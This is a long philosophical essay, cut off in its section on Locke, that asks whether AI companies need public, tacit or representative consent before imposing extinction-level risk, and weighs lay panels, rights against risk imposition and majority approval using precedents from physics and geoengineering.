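# Consent to Catastrophic Risk and Lay Approval of Frontier AI

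## The demand for consent and the idea of a lay panel

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the systems developers are building to surpass them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work. Some leading researchers and some heads of these companies think such systems could escape human control and kill everyone or nearly everyone, including people who had no part in making them. This possibility is an extinction-level risk. Other researchers of similar standing think the danger is remote, or that focusing on it distracts from harms AI already causes.

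Imposing a risk on people means exposing them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians, and chemical plants impose them on the towns downwind. Law and custom allow much of this without the consent of the people at risk, but a doctor who wants to try a dangerous treatment must first get the patient's agreement. The dispute over consent to frontier AI is partly about whether the people at risk must likewise agree first and, since nobody can consult eight billion people individually, whether a smaller group could agree for them. One candidate is a lay panel, a group of ordinary people, usually drawn by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and reach a decision or a recommendation.

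### The complaint

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the field's best-known textbooks, has made the complaint most bluntly. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this a "total dereliction of duty". Courthouse News carried the interview in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, and Bove (2026) covered it for Fortune in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Russell used nearly the same words about the company heads and added that they were playing "without our permission", according to the summary in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*.

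The addition changes what would solve the problem. If the problem is that governments fail to restrain companies, a government could fix it by strictly licensing and inspecting frontier systems, without consulting citizens. But a regulator's licence might not be enough if the problem is that citizens never gave permission.

Others have also raised the question of consent. *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, a February 2026 Daily Maverick column by Steven Boykey Sidley, quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris, who said that six people were deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". Sidley wanted a referendum but admitted that he had no idea what to put on the ballot paper. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has argued for stopping short of the most powerful systems. *Close the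 Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposed hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. The expanded version, *Keep the Future Human*, describes a few very large companies racing one another "with little meaningful regulation or external oversight". Aguirre leaves room for a later change of mind, given strong safety guarantees and "after a meaningful global dialogue".

The institute turned the complaint into a public demand with the Statement on Superintelligence, which launched on 22 October 2025 according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More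 than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The buy-in condition is separate from the safety condition. Under the Statement's wording, a system that every scientist thought safe would still be prohibited if the public did not want it. Not all the signatories seem to have this in mind. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell describing the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which covers the safety condition but leaves out public buy-in. In the same release, Aguirre addresses public consent directly: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that the institute had asked, and people found it unacceptable.

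In the institute's poll of Americans, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the present state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the result as 95 per cent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence, which presumably counts everyone outside the 5 per cent as an opponent, including the undecided. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether buy-in exists or what share of the public would be enough. Buy-in is also looser than consent, because a large majority can buy in to a project while a minority still refuses.

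### Who decides now

At present, AI companies decide for themselves whether to go ahead with training a new model. If one of them delays training to make its next model safer, people worried about extinction may welcome the delay. But the company made that choice alone, and it could have chosen to go ahead.

Russell told AFP that the head of each company would like to disarm but cannot do so unilaterally, because investors would fire them. The philosopher Huw Price attributes the difficulty to missing institutions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's procedures failed, but everybody knew whose job it was to judge whether the shuttle could fly. Price wrote that no institution yet had that job for AI. Legislators have since passed some laws, the largest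 being the European Union's AI Act, but Aguirre notes that the Act would not directly stop anyone from developing a dangerous system.

The companies have sometimes promised the public a share in their decisions. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites a plan Sam Altman of OpenAI once described to let people around the world elect representatives to a governance board, but no such board exists. The political theorist Hélène Landemore lists several smaller exercises in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The same year, OpenAI paid ten teams to prototype ways of collecting public views. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, and later two smaller rounds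 about chatbots. These exercises all concerned how products should behave, and the companies still decided for themselves whether to train more powerful models.

### Two precedents from physics

Experts have decided for everyone before. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, set off its first device in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. Physicists had worried that the explosion might start an unstoppable chain reaction in the air or oceans. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, Emil Konopinski demonstrated that this could not happen. Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world.

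In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) agrees that Konopinski and two colleagues fairly definitively refuted the idea, but notes that they conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for. They also thought further work highly desirable. So the physicists had a strong argument with a gap they acknowledged, whereas in the popular picture they went ahead with the question wide open.

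In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have called off the tests if the calculated chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it was slightly below. Kent could find no calculation that yields such a number. Hans Bethe, a central figure in the theoretical work, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton apparently chose for himself what risk to take with everyone's lives, which matters more to the question of consent than the true size of the risk. About 2.3 billion people were living in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an expected 7,000 deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people). Outsiders could not object to a project they did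 not know about, and the planners meant to keep it secret. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, when a storm threatened the test, one drawback of waiting was that more local residents would be awake and might see the operation.

The question arose again in 1999, this time in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a collider that smashes gold nuclei together, and some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that would convert everything they touched until they had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. They had good theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets impossible, which Kent does not contest. He challenges a further argument, which was roughly that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, so the chance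 of disaster must be below some limit.

How low a ceiling is low enough? One group arrived at two in a hundred million over the collider's ten-year life and called this "safe and stringent". The other group, in its first draft, wrote of "a comfortable margin of error" for assumptions under which the ceiling was only about one in 10,000; it later refined that figure to one in 100,000. Kent multiplied these ceilings by the six billion people then alive. Two in a hundred million allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 for up to 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, Kent reasons, and on ordinary principles of risk aversion a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the corresponding number. He also compared the ceilings with British rules for radioactive waste, which do not accept a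 yearly chance above about one in a million of killing some five people. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard would require a risk well below one in a million billion per year. (A ceiling is not an estimate, and Kent is careful to say that the true risk may have been exactly zero.)

After Kent's criticism, the second group withdrew its reassuring phrases. But the American government had authorised the collider partly based on the original draft, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked for approval again after the draft was revised.

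Kent's larger objection was that the acceptable level of risk depended on the "personal risk criteria of scientists" whom laboratory managers happened to consult, and who had no particular training in risk or public policy. He wanted people to broadly agree on thresholds in advance and the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment, but he did not ask for everyone's consent. Both precedents are easier cases than frontier AI in one respect, because the physicists could explain why nothing would happen, and no comparable argument exists for AI. Russell remarked in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that some of the people building AI put the chance of extinction at ten per cent or more.

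### Four things people mean by consent

If Compton or the Brookhaven managers had wanted the world's permission, it would have been unclear what they needed to get, because people use the word "consent" for at least four different things.

Actual consent is permission a person has in fact given, by word or by a recognised sign, as when a neighbour asks to borrow your ladder and you say yes. Medicine and research require a stronger form called informed consent, in which the person must be competent, understand the relevant facts, and be free to refuse.

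Tacit consent is consent we infer from conduct. A diner who orders a meal has agreed to pay for it, even if the waiter never mentioned payment. We can infer this because the diner knows the custom and could have left. The inference is weaker when a person knows less about the custom or is less free to leave.

Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree under stated conditions, although nobody has actually given permission. If your kitchen catches fire while you are on holiday and a passer-by breaks a window to put it out, they can reasonably say that you would have wanted it. This justification rests on a guess about you, or on a view about what any sensible person would accept.

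Representative consent, or proxy consent, is agreement that some people give on behalf of others. When a union's negotiators accept a pay offer, it binds all the members, including those who would have held out for more. The negotiators can bind them because the members earlier gave them the right to decide, which is called authorisation. Parents who sign a form for a school trip have that right because they are the child's parents, not because the child authorised them.

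When Harris and Russell complain that nobody asked, they mean actual consent, and on that point they are plainly right. Defenders of AI development have to appeal to other kinds of consent. They can say that people consent by using the products, that people would accept the bargain if they understood it, or that someone else may consent for them. A lay panel fits this last argument, but its members differ from elected negotiators and parents because they are picked by lottery and hold no office.

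### How a lay panel works

The technical name for choosing decision-makers by lottery is sortition. Practice varies, but a typical panel runs something like this.

A parliament, a ministry or some other sponsor sets the question. Its wording can limit what the panel decides: a panel asked only under what conditions a project may go ahead cannot reject it. The organisers then send invitations to several thousand randomly chosen addresses, and most people ignore them. A second draw selects perhaps a hundred members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. This draw can balance only the traits that the organisers measure, and people willing to give up several weekends may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how much they trust officials. Paying members and providing childcare help somewhat.

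Members then hear evidence from experts and interested parties, question them, and often ask for witnesses the organisers had not planned to call. Whoever chooses the speakers has a good deal of influence over the result, so careful organisers share that job among people who disagree. Between hearings, members talk in small groups, usually with a facilitator who keeps the loudest from taking over. This stage is meant to make members give reasons to people who do not already share them, and they may find out that their reasons are weak. Finally, the panel drafts its conclusions and votes, by simple majority or under a stricter rule such as two thirds.

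The effect of a panel's vote depends on what the sponsor promised beforehand. Sponsors usually promise that politicians will consider the result. Ireland and France have both run national panels, with mixed effects on policy. If a panel had a veto, no one would be entitled to proceed with a project it refused.

### What reformers have proposed for AI

The most concrete current scheme is the "People's AI Constitution Council", which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). The Council would consist of 100 Americans drawn by lottery, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions, which are documents setting out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow. Candidate constitutions could come from AI companies, research organisations, or any member of the public who gathered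 100,000 signatures. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would analyse the candidates for gaps and undue risks. Only companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three chosen constitutions.

Frazier prefers a lottery partly because open votes have gone badly. Facebook once put some of its policies to a vote of its users, and too few took part. A weakness of his design is that experts from government and industry would write the members' briefing material. More importantly for the question of consent, the Council would choose what sort of character a model should have, assuming that someone will build it, and would not approve any model or level of risk.

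Landemore's plan, published in August 2026, is wider and slower, with three tiers. Within months, companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would draft a global constitution from the answers. Real participants would then test and correct the draft in online deliberations with AI facilitators. The third tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace what came before. The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments still face some consequences for flouting.

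She acknowledges that the chatbot tier's users don't represent humanity as a whole, that the models have values of their own, and that the companies running the exercise have an interest in the outcome. She answers that men wrote the early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. That may be a fair point about whether an institution can earn legitimacy over time, but it doesn't show that the excluded women had consented. The comparison also fails for a mistake that kills everyone, because no later generation would be left to correct it.

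Another approach is to consider which jobs in AI governance suit an assembly. An assembly is very well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those values, because the work is slow and requires no engineering. It is also suited to judging afterward whether officials and companies kept within the agreed limits. It is not suited to diagnosing why a system has just failed, which requires specialists, speed, and details that may be dangerous to spread. Officials have to act at once in emergencies, but an assembly could decide beforehand how far they may go.

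Approving a frontier system involves both sides of this division, because it requires a technical estimate of how dangerous the system is and a non-technical judgement of how much danger is acceptable. A panel could take the estimate from experts and judge acceptability itself. Kent's complaint about the colliders was, in effect, that physicists had done both. A panel that set a binding limit on risk in advance would come closer to giving or withholding permission than anything in Frazier's or Landemore's plans.

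*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest plan for the kind of prohibition that the Statement's signatories want. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and put an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It keeps the number of decision-makers small so that the rules can change quickly. Other states could join, but the council would still consist of governments, so this plan does not include a lay panel either.

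### Reasons for asking the public that are not about consent

Most of these proposals are based on goals other than consent, and a panel can achieve those goals even if it is not an adequate way to get permission.

One argument for a lay panel is that ordinary people improve decisions. Landemore points out that the model Anthropic trained on public principles gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one. On this argument, a panel is justified only while it improves decisions, and a group of experts who reliably chose better would have a stronger claim to decide. The need for consent doesn't depend on who chooses better. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, and the surgeons may not operate anyway on the grounds that they know better.

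Keeping the public's trust is also a good reason for a company or laboratory to consult people. Frazier writes that AI companies are using up their "social license" and warns of a mass movement against the technology if they keep ignoring the matter. Kent, too, thought that scientists who dismiss catastrophic risks will lose the public's confidence. But trust is a state of mind and differs from consent. Skilful publicity can produce trust in people who have agreed to nothing, and people can give clear permission without it, as when someone signs a contract with a builder they do not much trust.

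Equality is the ideal closest to consent. *AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, has a section called "A Democratic Greenlight, Not Just Guardrails", which starts from the principle that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. On that principle, a technology that could reshape everyone's life more than any before it seems to need citizens' approval, not only regulation after it arrives. A lottery serves this ideal fairly well because it gives each person the same chance of a seat. But an equal chance of deciding is different from agreeing, because someone who was never drawn, or was drawn and outvoted, has had a fair share in the decision and may still refuse the risk.

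## Whether everyone exposed to a risk must agree to it

Cutting into a patient is assault unless she consents to it. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that the patient has a right over her own body and waives it when she consents. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, describe consent as a transaction that sets aside rights and prohibitions "in controlled and specific ways". The waiver covers only what the patient meant it to cover, so agreeing to lose an appendix is not agreeing to lose a kidney. If she refuses, the right still holds, which gives her what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* calls veto power.

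If an AI company needs a person's consent before exposing her to an extinction-level risk, she must have a right that her consent would waive. That right seems to be a right against the risk itself, rather than the more obvious right not to be killed, because a company that takes a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and gets lucky has killed nobody.

### A right against risk

The usual argument for a right not to have risks imposed on us relies on an example of Russian roulette. A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at B and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B, who is asleep, never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, observes that no amount of pleasure could justify what A did and that the state could fairly punish A for it. B has suffered no harm, yet A seems to have wronged B in particular.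 David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, explains this with his Risk Thesis, which holds that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts with a similar "prima facie" right, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it.

Judith Thomson, whose essays shaped much of this debate, rejected the Risk Thesis. By McCarthy's account, she counted it against a theory of rights if the theory implied that driving past someone infringes their rights. He also reports that in "Imposing Risks" she cautiously suggested, without endorsing the view, that it is hard to see what is wrong with judging acts by their actual consequences instead of their expected ones. On that view the lucky company did nothing wrong, at least as far as consequences go. Hansson gives a good counterexample. An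 engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy transport crosses it, knowing that it has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. Few people would say that she decided rightly. The view also gives the engineer no guidance when she has to decide, and with an extinction-level risk, people could learn whether the decision was right only if the disaster did not happen.

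A right against risk also limits how far planners may add up harms across people. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. The managers can send a repairman to fix it, with a 90 per cent chance that he dies, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas means ten. Hansson still thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Most of this objection disappears if the repairman volunteers, as we would expect if it rests on his rights.

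### The paralysis problem

If everyone has a right not to be put at risk, and only the holder can waive it, you need permission from everyone along your route to drive to work, because driving slightly raises each person's chance of death. One of them refuses. She wants to heat her house with coal, but you refuse because the smoke would slightly raise your own health risks. No airline can get permission from everyone under its flight paths. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates", and philosophers also call it the Paralysis Problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions. One is a threshold below which a risk infringes nobody's right, and the other is a right that others may sometimes infringe if they compensate the holder.

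A threshold fits ordinary practice fairly well. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed thresholds for concern about a risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and hardly anyone proposes a figure above one in 10,000. He adds that these are the levels people do accept, which may not be the levels they should accept. Smith puts the chance that your toaster starts a fire and kills a neighbour somewhere in the billionths. McCarthy imagines driving in the country every Sunday, with a one-in-a-million chance each time of killing Jones, who lives along the route. Smith and McCarthy made up these figures, but nobody asks permission to use a toaster or go for a drive.

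However, the size of the risk can't be all that matters. Smith imagines 100,000 revolvers, only one of them with a bullet in it. A picks one at random, spins the cylinder and fires at B. If each gun has six chambers, the chance of killing B is one in 600,000, and adding enough empty revolvers would bring it below the risk from the toaster. A would still be wrong to fire. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Hansson quotes, made a more theoretical objection to thresholds. He argued that a tradition on which stealing "a penny or a pin" violates someone's rights sets no lower limit on harms, so it has no principled way to set one on probabilities.

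A per-person threshold also doesn't account for how many people face a risk below it. In Smith's version of an example from McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where his one neighbour would face a one-in-1,000 risk, or in a river, where a million people would each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between the two figures, only dumping in the pond infringes a right. But if the risks are independent, the chance that somebody downstream is harmed is nearly two in three. The same problem arises with extinction. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would expose you to no more danger than Jones faces on a Sunday, although the two cases are plainly very different.

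McCarthy therefore keeps the right against even tiny risks but gives up the idea that rights are absolute. If you are away on holiday and a neighbour suddenly needs some of a drug you own to save his life, he may take it, because the good he gains far outweighs your loss. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of a ten-unit harm weighs the same as a 1 per cent chance of a 100-unit harm. The heavier the burden, the more good it takes to justify it. A pleasant drive justifies the risk to Jones, but speeding requires something like a critically injured passenger. Normally no amount of good justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation, so an experimenter needs the person's consent.

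McCarthy thinks people should ask before imposing a risk, even when the good outweighs the burden, unless asking would be unduly onerous, as it often is when the risk falls on many people or on people nobody can identify. This exemption removes only the duty to ask, and only when the good already outweighs the burden. A defender of frontier AI might claim it because asking eight billion people would be very onerous, but would still have to show that the good outweighs the burden. McCarthy leaves open the possibility that some burdens are too great for any good to outweigh.

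Smith objects that this solution makes a right worth very little, since a wish for toast can outweigh it. Smith also disputes McCarthy's explanation that low-risk roulette is worse than driving because the roulette player intends to impose the risk, whereas the driver merely foresees it. Suppose A's toaster is broken and somebody offers to make A toast in return for a round of low-risk roulette on B. A now wants only the toast, not to endanger B, but playing is hardly any better than before. Presumably no AI company wants to endanger anyone either, but if Smith is right, that is not enough to make its executives' conduct as acceptable as the Sunday driver's.

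In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick explored letting people do risky things but making them compensate either everyone they expose or only those they harm. Motor insurance works roughly in the second way. Nobody holds a veto, so traffic keeps moving, and the right still matters because infringing it creates a debt. In McCarthy's example, the neighbour who took your drug owes you for it. Thomson saw this debt as a sign that he had infringed your right, even though he acted permissibly. But paying for your broken leg does not give a driver your permission to break it. Compensation is a substitute for consent, and it works only where payment can make up for the loss.

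Hansson's own solution is based on reciprocity. He first considers allowing a risk whenever somebody's benefit outweighs it, but this would let people exploit one another. He then considers allowing a risk only when the exposed person herself benefits, but this would stop all traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for you. You do, however, gain from an arrangement that lets both of you drive. Similarly, you may live near a factory whose products you never use while somebody else lives near the factory that supplies you. Hansson also requires fairness, because a society could otherwise put all its dangerous work on a lower class whose members were only marginally better off than they would be outside that society. His final rule is that any risk to a person must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

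Frontier AI fits this rule badly at present. A few companies impose the risk, and the people exposed have no matching freedom to endanger the companies. Defenders would have to rely on the benefits, showing that they are large enough and fairly shared. Even then, meeting the rule would show only that the arrangement was justifiable to each person, not that she had agreed to it.

### From one taxi to eight billion people

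In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (August 2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applies these questions to AI companies. He imagines you in a taxi with your two closest family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you say no.

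Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a model called GPT-5. He thinks Altman's duty of restraint is stronger for three reasons. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, the stakes on both sides are vastly larger, and the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asked for consent. The 1 per cent risk in the taxi is already 10,000 times the risk to Jones, and the figure of ten per cent or more that Russell attributed to some AI builders would be at least 100,000 times. On those numbers, no ordinary threshold would excuse the companies from asking. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is closer to that of the toaster will reply that the companies need not ask, and a theory of rights cannot settle which estimate is right.

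Häggström does not conclude that Altman needs everyone's informed consent. He argues that if each person had a veto, no project that affects many people could ever go ahead, and the technological progress behind much of the world's wealth would stop. He also argues that a procedure without individual vetoes shouldn't be called informed consent because, in Hansson's words, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

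Informed consent is also hard to apply outside medicine for reasons unrelated to the veto. A doctor knows who the patient is, but the makers of a new technology often can't say whom it will affect. Patients also mostly share their doctors' aim of making them better, so accepting or refusing a proposed treatment covers most of what they care about. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, contrasts this with people who opposed 3G phone masts because they saw no need for the service, only "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asking them to accept or refuse a finished mast would come too late. Asveld concludes that technology needs a more extensive procedure than medicine, one that gives each individual less power to decide. Similarly, if a company asked someone to approve a finished AI system, she would have no chance to say that she would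 have preferred a different kind of system, or none.

A possible compromise is to match people's power to what they have at stake. Someone who might lose her life would keep a veto, while someone who might lose a pleasant view would get only a hearing. This would save many useful projects from trivial objections, but it doesn't help with an extinction-level risk, because everyone's life is at stake and everyone would keep a veto. One could discount each person's stake by the probability of losing it, but her say would then again depend on a probability that experts dispute.

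The closest precedent is probably geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for governing it, researchers should ideally get the prior informed consent of those their work affects. Pak-Hang Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, considers this practically impossible for global projects. Researchers could not ask everyone, let alone future generations, and no one could opt out of a changed climate. It is also unclear how to inform people adequately when the scientists themselves are deeply uncertain.

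Wong says that critics who call geoengineering undemocratic tend to assume that people must agree to it directly. This assumption comes from an ideal of democracy in which everyone subject to a decision takes part in it. People who prefer representative government may be satisfied if citizens would accept the institutions that decide. Wong doesn't choose between these ideals or conclude that geoengineering must be illegitimate. He reports a proposal by three other researchers that decisions would be legitimate if they came from legitimate institutions that represented everyone affected and respected their moral rights. Under this proposal, an AI developer would not have to ask each person, but no such institution exists for AI. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, go further and argue that others can override a refusal of solar geoengineering, because consent is not absolute. They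 make this argument in the context of a worsening climate crisis. For it to apply to AI, a company would have to identify a similar emergency and show that not building its system was dangerous too.

### What a majority's yes does for those who said no

Häggström gives up on universal consent but still thinks that companies may not proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". He points out that even success would upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters know the subject well, and he says neither condition is met.

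His own taxi example counts against this. If two of the three passengers are in a hurry and vote to jump, but the third says no, most people would think the driver should wait. The two are willing to risk their own lives, but their vote gives them no authority over the third passenger.

Writers on public health have dealt with the same problem on a smaller scale in water fluoridation. Most residents of a town may want fluoride in their water, but the rest have to drink it too. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that this is not paternalism, because the purpose is to serve the majority who want it, not to improve the minority against their will. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* objects that, whatever the purpose, the minority lose an option they wanted to keep. It also distinguishes group consent from voting. Patients on a ward cannot vote to treat someone who refuses, so group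 agreement must involve more than a majority vote to justify treating those who refuse as though they had agreed.

There is also no obvious percentage of members whose agreement amounts to the group's consent. The same paper describes a community of 24 considering a gambling ban. Twenty are addicts who want the ban for their own sake, two hardly gamble and support it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and object. Suppose the group consents only if 70 per cent of its members agree out of self-interest. Twenty out of 24 is 83 per cent, so the group consents. Then five more people who hardly gamble move in and support the ban for the addicts' sake. Only 69 per cent now agree out of self-interest, so the group no longer consents, although nobody new has objected. But fully counting the agreement of those who hardly gamble would let people with nothing to lose give up other people's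 options. The paper concludes that a sensible rule must depend on people's motives and what each person stands to gain or lose, as well as on the number who agree.

Everyone who votes to accept an extinction-level risk is risking their own life as well as other people's. This makes a yes vote more respectable, but people may still have very different reasons for it. A dying patient who hopes that AI will find a cure has less to lose than a healthy twenty-year-old who would be content to wait.

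The best case for majority rule is that refusing a risk also imposes something on people. In the taxi example, a refusal means a five-minute delay. If one passenger were bleeding to death, another passenger's veto would be much harder to defend, and a dying patient could object to a ban on AI for the same reason. When some people must lose whatever happens, a vote is a fair way to decide who. It treats the objectors as equals, but they still have not consented. It also matters who votes. An election in the United States could bind American companies, but it could hardly give permission on behalf of people in India.

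### When the harm is extinction

People who lose a vote can usually avoid the result or try to reverse it, but extinction removes both options. Someone who dislikes fluoridated water can buy bottled water or move to another town, but no one can move away from an AI that kills everyone. A minority that loses an argument about taxes can try to win the next election and reverse the decision. That chance is a large part of why losers accept majority rule, and it would not exist after extinction because there would be no voters left.

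Compensation after a catastrophe fails too, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A company could conceivably pay people in advance for bearing the risk. McCarthy treats a risk of harm as equivalent, in deciding what is permissible, to a smaller but certain harm, and he believes that in a few cases people owe compensation for a risk even if no harm follows. But if people can't refuse the risk, paying them for it is a forced sale. Lawsuits and prison, the threats that make ordinary companies careful, would also do little to deter someone who expected either to succeed or to die with everyone else.

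Catastrophic risks also differ statistically from everyday ones. Regulators who set car safety rules can reasonably aim for the fewest expected deaths, because good and bad luck roughly even out over thousands of accidents. Hansson argues that this reasoning has an absolute limit, because no number of other decisions, however good, could even out the effects of a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. The same is surely true of extinction.

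Asking beforehand matters more here because the usual ways of putting things right afterwards are missing, but eight billion people are no easier to ask, and one person's refusal would still block everyone else. A strict believer in the veto could accept that consequence for extinction-level risks alone, which would stop a handful of projects but not cars or aeroplanes, since they don't threaten everyone at once. Even this narrow veto needs a threshold of probability, because almost any act has some minute chance of setting off a catastrophe. Häggström makes this point about crossing the street, using the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 as his example.

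### Whether anyone could consent to an unpredictable system

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that valid consent to advanced AI is impossible even in principle, because nobody can predict what a system more intelligent than its makers will do, or therefore know what they would be agreeing to. O'Neill (2001) had earlier raised a similar doubt about people's genetic data in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warning that informed consent offers only a limited justification for using such data, and might offer even less as computers came to store and handle it.

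The best reply to Yampolskiy is that consent doesn't require knowing what will happen. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. The first volunteer to take a new drug doesn't know what it will do to her, and neither do the researchers. She can still consent to taking it if they tell her that its effects are unknown and possibly fatal. By the same reasoning, a person could consent to the building of a system that nobody can predict and that might kill everyone. The worst outcome is easy to explain. Yampolskiy has more of a point about outcomes in which everyone survives but society changes beyond recognition, since these may be harder to describe. And if a company told people its system was safe, they would not have consented to a dangerous one.

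If Yampolskiy is right that people can't understand advanced AI well enough to consent to it, the companies are no better off. A person needs to understand something about a proposal to accept it, but she can refuse it without understanding it, as people do with contracts they can't follow. People, including those on a lay panel, would then be able to refuse advanced AI but not approve it.

Whether a company may override a refusal is a separate question, and much of the answer depends on empirical facts that no theory of rights can provide: whether a given system is more like the toaster or the jump over the canal, who would gain from it, and what would happen to people if nobody built it.

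## Whether using AI products counts as agreeing to their risks

An AI company that needs people's agreement might argue that it already has their tacit consent, which is consent inferred from what people do. More than a billion people have chosen to use these products, they can stop whenever they like, and their business helps pay for the next system. Truthdig complained that the companies had never asked people whether they wanted chatbots, but on this view people showed that they did by signing up.

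OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports Alphabet's statement of 28 October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two companies' figures overlap, so they can't be added together, and some seven billion people do not use OpenAI's products in a given week. Still, if use counts as consent, frontier AI has the consent of more people than any government, since the largest election in history, India's in 2024, drew about 640 million voters.

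### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that a government has authority over people only if they consent to it. Hardly anyone had ever sworn to obey a government, so he relied on tacit consent. He argued that anyone who enjoys part of a government's territory thereby agrees to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, lodges for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

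Locke thought that a traveller who uses a road agrees to obey the law only while he is on it, and does not become a member of the society that built it. He also thought that nobody could give a ruler absolute power over his life, because nobody has such power over himself. By analogy, someone who uses a chatbot agrees to follow its rules while she uses it, but this does not amount to agreeing that its maker may risk her life with the next chatbot it builds.

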